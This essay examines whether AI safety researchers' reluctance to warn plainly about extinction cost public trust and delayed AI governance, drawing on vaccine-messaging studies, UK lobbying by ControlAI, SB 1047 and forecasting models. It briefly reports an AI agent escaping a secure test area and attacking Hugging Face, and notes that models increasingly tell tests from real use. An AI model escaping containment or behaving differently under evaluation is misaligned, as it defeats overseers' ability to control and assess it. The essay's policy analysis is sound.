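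The comparison with AGI is loose. Participants were already familiar with the health authorities, which wanted them to accept a product, whereas AI safety researchers want people to worry about one. Petersen and colleagues also compared reactions to different messages, and did not test how people react when they discover that someone misled them.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing that. The study randomly assigned 328 British adults to read a government announcement about vaccine effectiveness that sounded either certain or uncertain, then gave everyone conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government. Their intention to get vaccinated also fell further, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34, 95% CI 0.12 to 0.56). That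 is a modest effect from a single announcement. A group that repeats a mild message for years might lose more trust when the facts contradict it, or less if people have forgotten the message.

People who feel misled may be reacting to confusion as much as to concealment. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed messages they could not understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. People's explanations of their own attitudes are often unreliable, but these suggest that AI researchers could lose the public's trust by being hard to understand, even if they withheld nothing.

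Most experiments on AI warnings have not measured trust in the people who give them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a study of 500 people and chatbots that give health information. Participants who saw a structured message about the risks rated their trust in the chatbots at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who did not. Warnings are often meant to reduce trust in a product, so this result does not indicate whether participants trusted the source of the warning.

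None of these experiments measures how the AI safety community's silence has affected its reputation. A researcher could test this fairly easily by showing all participants the same warning about AGI and telling half of them that the speaker had believed it for years while saying something milder. The difference in trust between the two groups would directly estimate the harm. Another group could read about a speaker who had openly declined to comment, which would show whether that damages trust less.

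### What the polls measure

Recent polls show widespread worry about AI, which is different from trust in the people who warn about it:

- 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a Politico poll cited by Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.
- American voters had a more negative view of AI, on balance, than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, in an NBC News poll that Transformer reported in spring 2026.
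- Existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic, also reported by Transformer.

Given the Politico figure, silence is unlikely to have left most Americans unwilling to believe in the danger. But that belief may not have come from the AI safety community. Films, people's own use of AI and the summer's news about rogue agents could all have contributed. People can also fear AI while distrusting everyone who talks about it. These polls cannot show whether people would be more worried, or would have become worried sooner, if researchers had spoken plainly ten years ago.

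### When blunt warnings cost trust

Some people distrust the community because of what it has said openly. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared academics' old attitude towards alignment researchers with the suspicion people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The article, from an outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that the field gave up some of the credibility of academic science by building its own institutions outside peer review. More talk about extinction would not have restored that credibility unless outsiders could also check the research behind the warnings.

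The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a badly run popular movement could destroy one of the community's main strengths, its reputation for expertise. He has some grounds for concern. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5%. Listeners who know that figure may think speakers who present extinction as nearly certain are extremists. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so researchers might give a higher figure now.

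Research on health messages offers some support for this worry. The US Centers for Disease Control changed its message to say that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, contrary to the scientific consensus. A study described by the University of Erfurt found that the new message reduced trust in health authorities. The parallel is limited because the evidence against such a link is strong, while experts seriously disagree about AGI. A study in *PNAS Nexus* may be more relevant. According to The Communication Initiative, it found that balanced messages that discuss uncertainty seem more trustworthy than persuasive ones, particularly to people who do not already agree.

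The closest test of a blunt AI warning took place at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

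The talk evidently did not repel most of the newcomers. But they had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and the surveys did not measure whether people trusted Soares. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have been less impressed. Two experts are also too few to show that blunt warnings put experts off.

Researchers can be frank about AGI without being certain. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction can say so, give the reasons and explain why other experts disagree. Calling the risk manageable or saying that everyone will die would misrepresent that view. The vaccine experiments support this kind of frankness, although they can't show how many people would act on what they were told.

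## Did cautious speech delay AI governance?

Cautious speech probably delayed AI governance, mainly because it left legislators uninformed and campaigners short of proposals when AI became a public subject in 2023. Even ministers who trust their advisers can't act on a danger those advisers never mention. But governments have heard plain warnings since then and have passed few binding rules, so silence can explain only part of the delay.

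### Why advisers avoided extinction

Many people who worked on AI policy feared that talk of extinction was too far outside the Overton window. They also feared losing access to officials, who invite experts who seem serious to technical and diplomatic meetings and are warier of campaigners. Talking about current issues, such as deepfakes, avoided both problems because politicians already cared about them.

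The director of a French AI safety think tank has described a joint submission that about ten organisations wrote to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for "red lines" on dangerous AI. They intended the submission to gain them access to officials, and worried that an official who disagreed with any risk they named would dismiss all of it. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The director's group argued for naming some, and after two weeks of discussion it sent its own submission.

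Other people said little for reasons unrelated to tactics. In the 2023 forum discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a reader asked why nobody had prepared a public campaign ten or fifteen years earlier. One person replied that the field had been tiny, and that its technical researchers were mostly "computer science nerds" with no particular talent for talking to people. Voters cared far more about the economy and health care, and any plan would have become outdated every couple of years because nobody knew which policies to ask for.

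But another participant recalled that the community's thinkers had little faith in public debate and sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach. One researcher had joined an AI company partly to advise decision-makers privately, and thought this had worked fairly well, but was surprised by how suddenly opinion changed in 2023 and wished more "huge asks" had been ready.

### Alfour's case against avoidance

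Gabriel Alfour thinks the policy experts misjudged which step was hard. In his February 2026 essay accusing the community of avoiding the subject, he wrote that they worried about persuading lawmakers, when most lawmakers had never heard of AGI, superintelligence or the risk of extinction. ControlAI therefore concentrated on getting lawmakers' attention, mostly with cold emails, and then briefing them in person. Alfour considered persuasion the easiest step because lawmakers want themselves and everyone else to stay alive.

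When ControlAI showed its campaign statement to several parliamentary staff and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. García Martínez, who gave the briefings, almost believed them. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find because early signatories felt they were taking a risk. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues to ControlAI.

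By the time of Alfour's essay, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 supported its campaign. He concluded that the community was ten years late in informing the public and its leaders, and that AI companies had used the time to get a head start.

The signatures show that the advisers' prediction was wrong, at least for Britain in 2025. They are weaker evidence that lawmakers fear extinction, because lawmakers could sign without saying they feared it. The word "extinction" appears only in the statement's opening sentence, which reports what Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have said. In the rest of the statement, the signatories describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

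### What the signatures are worth

A critic on LessWrong counted only about 35 of the House of Commons' 650 MPs among the 112 supporters. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Thirty-three MPs had supported a different motion about AI that month, so the critic suspected that a few dozen MPs would sign most things critical of AI. The critic also looked up five of the MPs at random. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres' effect on the climate.

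Another reader pointed out that a politician risks little by signing a statement, but a law that stops companies from making a lot of money needs supporters who accept the whole argument.

Alfour answered that his essay was about avoidance and was not meant as a report on ControlAI's impact. That is a fair reply to anyone who still thinks politicians can't bear to hear about extinction. But he had also dismissed people who test AI models or work for government safety institutes as part of the avoidance, and 112 signatures are not evidence that briefing lawmakers achieves more than their work does.

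By May 2026 the total had reached 125, including 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza compared this with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. lgonza declared a conflict of interest as a member of a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The result looks more ordinary if we count only MPs, who have most of the power to make law.

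| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership) | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

ControlAI did this with about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there, and a subject few MPs knew about. The other campaigns started with familiar issues. The Big Ask also asked less of MPs, who could support it just by signing a motion, but about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and a climate law followed.

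García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but ControlAI went from gaining about eight supporters a month up to February 2026 to about four a month from then until May. In August ControlAI still gave the total as "over 125", although by then it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. One explanation is that it had begun asking its existing supporters to do more.

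### From signatures to a bill

In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction and to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed amending a cyber security bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment.

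On 8 September Sobel introduced a full bill drafted by ControlAI, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its first listed purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence within the United Kingdom. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, a much larger request than the original statement had made.

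*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government refused to back a ban. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there, and that the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). A lawyer quoted in the same article said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a company that trains a model on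 unlicensed material, but the law does not forbid the company to build the model.

This record answers part of the LessWrong critic's complaint. The critic had doubted that any MP treated an AI takeover as one of their main issues, and Sobel has since put two proposals before Parliament. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that Lake, the MP whose speech the critic had found, planned to use a Commons debate to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described the debate as the first of its kind. But Breese noted in October that no country yet had a law specifically about superintelligence.

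### Was SB 1047 too bold or too mild?

In the United States, the argument about caution centres on SB 1047, a Californian bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Nate Soares knew some of the people who helped draft it and had advised them to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and to include rules strong enough to avert it.

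In his 2025 MIRI essay on courage, Soares described the bill as more or less a requirement for companies to file annual safety reports. That understates the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. But the bill did not describe AI as a threat to human survival.

One of the drafters took the veto as proof that Soares's advice was wrong. The drafter thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law.

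Senator Ted Cruz warned that AI regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance warned that it would entrench the largest technology companies. Soares thought they had mistaken a response to an extinction threat for ordinary regulation of a young industry, and that the bill's mildness had encouraged the mistake. He asked why its supporters would request annual reports if they really believed everyone might die. He thought listeners notice this kind of mismatch and become suspicious.

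Soares acknowledged that each of them could explain the veto by what they already believed, so it could not settle the dispute. Newsom's stated reasons don't settle it either. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, but he could have said this because he wanted a bolder bill or because he wanted a polite reason to side with the industry.

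A critic asked Soares whose mind a stricter bill would have changed. The AI companies and venture capitalists who lobbied against SB 1047 would have fought harder, and Cruz's worry about China applies even more to a stricter law. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, openly aimed at preventing extinction, rather than the same one with more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory.

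Later events support the drafter's view of what could pass. In September 2025, after Soares's essay appeared, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, so a cautious bill could still mention loss of control. It is harder to say whether a blunter bill in 2024 would have taught politicians more by failing, and nobody has tested this.

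### Soares's evidence from book endorsements

In 2025, Soares had better evidence that people would listen to blunt warnings. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked for advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which does not soften its message. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Nearly everyone they reached through a loose personal connection responded well, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry.

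Soares acknowledged that this evidence was selective. Few of the famous people he emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. He and his colleagues tried to record all their attempts in a table, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so he may have forgotten some failures. Praising a book as important also commits a person to much less than voting to shut down an industry.

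The officials' response, which matters most for governance, was mixed. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it in public. Soares also described a dinner at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had held back because they wrongly feared the official would disagree. But officials also keep quiet in public, and an adviser who speaks plainly to them in private cannot make them repeat it in a debate.

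The drafter of SB 1047 was impressed and told Soares that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their view of what people in Washington would accept. But the drafter added that just because courage worked in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023.

The critic made a similar point, arguing that attitudes in Washington had changed almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, which was why he had suggested the book to Yudkowsky. Even if he is right, that was after ChatGPT's release, and neither his experience nor ControlAI's shows that politicians would have responded in 2015.

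### The case for patience

Anton Leicht argues that campaigners should wait, for reasons unrelated to reputation. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* places the most important period between the widespread use of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. Leicht thinks politicians will seriously consider measures on the scale superintelligence would require only once AGI has disrupted jobs and politics, and that experts can't design good ones until they see how the technology is developing. Specific proposals for superintelligence have so far been easy to misinterpret and have mostly turned out not to apply.

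Leicht would rather prepare governments to decide well when the time comes. That means addressing AI's effects on jobs, spreading access to AI across countries so that fewer feel threatened, and making sure officials understand the technology. Otherwise, mass unemployment or a war could push governments into reckless decisions when they most need to be careful.

Leicht acknowledges that the argument assumes a gap between AGI and superintelligence that is probably measured in years, and that it excludes readers who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. The case for waiting weakens as that gap shrinks, and AI is now doing a growing share of AI research. Politicians are also willing to make drastic proposals before AGI has transformed the economy, as the bills of 2026 show, though none of those bills has passed yet.

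Even if Leicht is right about legislation, an adviser could still mention extinction while recommending only that the government hire more technical staff, so that officials would know why the staff were needed.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, is cautious for a different reason. He takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that governments acting early will lock in bad rules. The weight this concern deserves depends largely on the likelihood of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can reasonably wait for better information, but at 50% most people would usually prefer a flawed rule now.

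### What governments did after the warnings of 2023

Governments responded quickly to the open letters of 2023, but mostly without imposing legal requirements. In July, less than two months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute. The following May, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

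Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The binding rules that survived were narrower, and the most important came from the European Union. Its AI Act began in 2021 as a product safety law for AI, and legislators added duties for developers of the most powerful models after such models appeared. People who preferred to work on current issues can fairly claim this as a success, since Europe could add rules about extreme harms to a law about ordinary ones.

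Bolder proposals came in 2026, after AI agents began causing trouble in public. In July OpenAI revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that within days a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act was before the US Congress. On 23 September, two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became a national story, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, comparable to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’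 ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

Pinsent Masons thought the ban was unlikely to advance far in a Republican-majority Congress. The AI companies' calls for a slower pace that month were not binding, so any company could ignore them if its rivals sped up.

### How much of the delay can silence explain?

Britain is a useful test because its ministers had heard the warnings about advanced AI and put other things first. The Labour Party promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, before ControlAI gave its first briefing. In February 2026, a government spokesman told the House of Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security, according to a Parallel Parliament transcript. Yet when peers asked about AI legislation that July, the government pointed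 to a bill meant to promote growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 30 November, less than three months after his government declined to support Sobel's ban, Burnham warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026).

Lobbying is one likely reason. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department held almost nine meetings with companies for every one with anybody else. Ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time, and they were hearing mostly from companies, though meetings do not prove undue influence and ControlAI was mainly trying to see ordinary MPs and peers. For the United States, García Martínez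 cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon alone.

Foreign rivalry was also an obstacle to regulation. According to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, critics of the British government blamed pressure from Washington as well as lobbying. American politicians who opposed restrictions usually mentioned China. More candour from experts might have weakened that objection, but it could not have ended the rivalry.

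Before 2023, the main obstacle to AI governance was probably weak evidence. An expert who warned a minister in 2015 could cite a philosophical argument and a program that played video games. Today an expert can describe an agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company. Earlier candour might have convinced a few officials, but a parliament seems very unlikely to have restricted systems that nobody had built.

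Silence probably did more harm by leaving people unprepared. ControlAI helped Sobel draft his emergency shutdown powers in March 2026, four months before the attack on Hugging Face, so MPs already had a proposal when the news broke. Few other institutions have had such help. The French think tank's director examined 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that about 7% raised something like loss of control, while fewer than 1% described a threat to humanity's existence. By the director's count, about 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023 but still only 7% of the total.

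The Big Ask campaign took three and a half years to go from launch to a climate law, which gives a rough sense of how much sooner an AI law might have come. At that pace, ControlAI, which began its cold outreach to Parliament in December 2024, would get a law in mid-2028. A similar campaign begun straight after the extinction statement of May 2023 would have got one in late 2026, about 19 months earlier. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because the climate campaign had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and a subject the public already accepted. An earlier AI campaign would still have faced the same lobbyists, and would have started without the incidents that made 2026 different.

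## When does a warning come too late to matter?

An AI law that passes 19 months sooner helps only if it passes before AGI arrives. An expert who plays down AGI prospects can always plan to speak plainly later, when the evidence is stronger and the risk of looking foolish is smaller. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people with such plans would probably still be waiting when AGI arrived.

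### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. The experimenters let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Within four minutes, 75% of the students who were alone had reported the smoke, but only one of eight groups of three had. Five of the groups never reported it, although the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student reported the smoke only 10% of the time.

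If three students had each decided independently, with a 75% chance of speaking up, at least one would have done so about 98% of the time. The students were evidently influencing each other. Nobody wants to panic over something harmless, so each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that there is no danger. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

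Later research supports the general finding. In 2011 Fischer and colleagues pooled more than 100 studies with over 7,500 participants and found that people help less when others are present, though the difference was smaller when the emergency was unmistakable. This is worrying for AGI because experts still disagree about what the signs mean.

Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm gets people to leave a building even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. One reader replied that people also leave because schools have drilled them to do so since childhood. If so, governments could choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone and rehearse their response to it.

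### Why people may never agree on a signal

Yudkowsky predicted that people would be able to argue about every sign of AGI until somebody had built it.

A new technology can look distant even to the people who are about to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. By Yudkowsky's account, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he produced one in 1942. People further from the work know even less, because the date depends on what the leading team knows, not what the average researcher knows. A reader who thought AGI was further away objected that seeing no evidence of a secret AGI is still evidence, though weak, that there isn't one.

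Yudkowsky also doubted that confident experts had worked out their forecasts. At a conference where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation typically said 121 years, while those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply typically said 44. A reader pointed out that the first group had just given dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs, which may have pushed their last answer later. Even so, a change in the questions would not have moved the forecasts of people with a settled view by 77 years.

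The milestones have since passed much as he expected. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that many people once thought would show that AGI was imminent. AI now does all of them, but none produced general agreement that AGI was imminent. Another candidate was the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

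But Yudkowsky probably underestimated how much people would do without agreeing on when AGI would arrive. One of his readers suggested in 2017 that an AI-related accident might change public attitudes at once. The escaped agent that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had some of that effect, since legislators proposed emergency powers within days while experts' forecasts still differed by decades.

### How silence adds to the calm

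Experts who hide their worry resemble the actors in the smoke experiment. An ordinary student might glance at the vent or look uneasy, and the others could see that concern. The actors showed none, and the one real student in the room rarely spoke up.

A few people keeping quiet can silence many more. Suppose 40 out of 100 experts are worried about AGI, but each will say so only after five others have. Nobody goes first, so all 100 seem calm, and a minister reasonably concludes that experts see no problem. If five of the worried experts speak anyway, the other 35 follow, and expert opinion seems to change overnight even though no one has changed their mind.

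Real people vary in how many others must speak out before they will, but ControlAI saw a similar pattern when its first ten parliamentary supporters were the hardest to recruit. In 2023 a member of the AI safety community also observed that senior scientists' signatures were making it easier for quietly concerned researchers to speak.

### Acting early and acting on good evidence

Speaking early would not have given governments good evidence about what to do. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

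Collingridge's answer was to proceed by trial and error, in small steps and with flexible designs, so that people could learn from minor mistakes. That works for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but not for a superintelligence that people cannot correct, because they may not get a second try.

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its risks. Governments may entrench ineffective rules by acting too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive evidence.

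The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 with a cut-off of December 2025, said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR estimated that one model could complete tasks that take a person just over three hours, with 80% success. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a minister who relied on the first would have been badly out of date within months.

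Better evidence may also not appear when people expect it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

Silence makes both dilemmas worse. A technology is easiest to steer while only a few specialists understand where it may lead. If those specialists keep quiet, officials know less than they otherwise would.

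### A simple timing model

Let w be the year of a warning and D the number of years people need to respond to it. The warning helps only if AGI arrives after w + D. D can vary widely, because a response could mean passing a law, negotiating a treaty or finding out how to align a powerful system. Five years is plausible for passing and enforcing a national law, since Britain's climate campaign took three and a half years just to get one passed. Ten years may be optimistic for a treaty that China and the United States both obey.

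Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster who interviews AI researchers.

- The researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for "full automation", according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other debater, puts that chance above 50%.

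- The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050, and the median superforecaster 2047. They were forecasting when most members of their panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

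The panel's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Under that condition, the experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The following table shows by how many years each warning would beat or miss AGI if it arrived on the date given.

| Year of warning | Years needed | AGI must arrive after | Patel (2030) | Erdil (2040) | Expert panel (2050) |
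|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 2022 | 8 years to spare | 18 years to spare | 28 years to spare |
| 2017 | 10 | 2027 | 3 years to spare | 13 years to spare | 23 years to spare |
| 2027 | 5 | 2032 | 2 years too late | 8 years to spare | 18 years to spare |
| 2027 | 10 | 2037 | 7 years too late | 3 years to spare | 13 years to spare |

Assuming a response takes ten years, delaying the warning from 2017 to 2027 does harm in this model if AGI arrives between 2027 and 2037. By the panel's figures, the chance of this is below 20%, whereas Patel considers it very likely. Alfour's complaint that the community was ten years late is therefore much more serious if Patel is right.

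There are reasons to expect the panel's dates to move closer to Patel's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in an earlier round, the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI solved one in autumn 2026, after the panel had made its AGI forecast in April and May.

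Patel, by contrast, watched AI's progress in mathematics and, within about three months, changed a forecast of "at least the better part of a decade" to 2030 or sooner. Toby Ord has cautioned that AI is proving theorems without yet showing much ability to ask powerful questions. Patel replies that AI companies mostly need persistent work on well-defined problems, at which AI already excels. That is a good argument about AI research, but it applies less to the other occupations in the panel's definition.

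### The response time can change

The model treats the response time, D, as fixed, but people respond faster to clear evidence. In 2017 a government might have needed 15 years to act on an argument about systems nobody had built. It would then have acted by 2032, the same year as if it had been warned in 2027 and needed five years. Waiting for stronger evidence leads to earlier action only if each year of waiting shortens the response time by more than a year.

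People can also shorten the response time by preparing before they raise any alarm. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety said they had expected a surge of interest in AI as early as 2022 and had moved from technical work to writing explanations of its risks. The researcher held back one finished paper for months until GPT-4 came out, and thought another had appeared about a year too early. Waiting to publish made sense because the work was ready, but staying silent without preparing anything doesn't shorten the response.

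A warning that comes too late for a treaty may still be in time for a simpler measure. In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slowed down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. He wanted labs to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A company can make that decision in days, although improving its security takes longer.

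### The cost of a false alarm

The timing model favours speaking as early as possible because it leaves out what happens when a warning seems to be wrong. In 2023, soon after the open letters, a member of the community worried that the campaign had succeeded too early. If AGI was more than ten years away, people in 2028 might remember 2023 as the year when everyone foolishly expected to die. Politicians who had risked their reputations would be embarrassed, and so harder to persuade just as the danger became acute.

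Others thought this unlikely, because AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 even if AGI was decades away. The person who had raised the worry agreed that this was a strong counterargument. But another participant thought that impressive and apparently harmless products would make the warnings look sillier, since people would enjoy the benefits without seeing the predicted disaster.

So far the optimists have been closer to the truth. AI's progress since 2023 has made that year's warnings look less foolish, and the political backlash has been more about the motives of the people who gave them than about failed predictions. But someone who says superintelligence will arrive in 2027 could still look foolish by 2028.

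Critics have already attacked forecasters for moving their dates. In late 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* compared them to Elon Musk, who had said every year for about seven years that Tesla's cars would be fully autonomous in about a year. The critic complained that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved to 2028 and then 2029, and that the Metaculus date for AGI had slipped from 2030 to 2033 in one year. At that rate, the Metaculus date would be 2057 by the time 2033 arrived, though the critic admitted this extrapolation was ridiculous.

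Forecast dates have moved in both directions since then. In mid-2026 Lifland and colleagues reported slightly shorter timelines, and they shortened them again in later forecasts. The critic also wrote that the world was "not even close to the moment" for AGI, which is much harder to defend after the progress of 2026.

A forecast date can also keep moving later without anyone making a mistake. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, the expected wait is 20 rolls, even if the next roll will be a 1. If each roll stands for a year, there is a 36% chance that 20 years pass without a 1, and a perfect forecaster would still say "20 more years" at the end of them. Real forecasters also learn from events, so they should explain what made them change their dates.

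### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives so soon that only a warning given today can help, and a 90% chance that a later warning would still be in time. If governments heed half of all warnings, speaking today adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a timely response. But if AGI does not arrive soon, today's warning looks like a false alarm. If that lowers the chance of governments heeding the later warning from 50% to 40%, speaking today also subtracts 9 points (90% of 10), so waiting is better.

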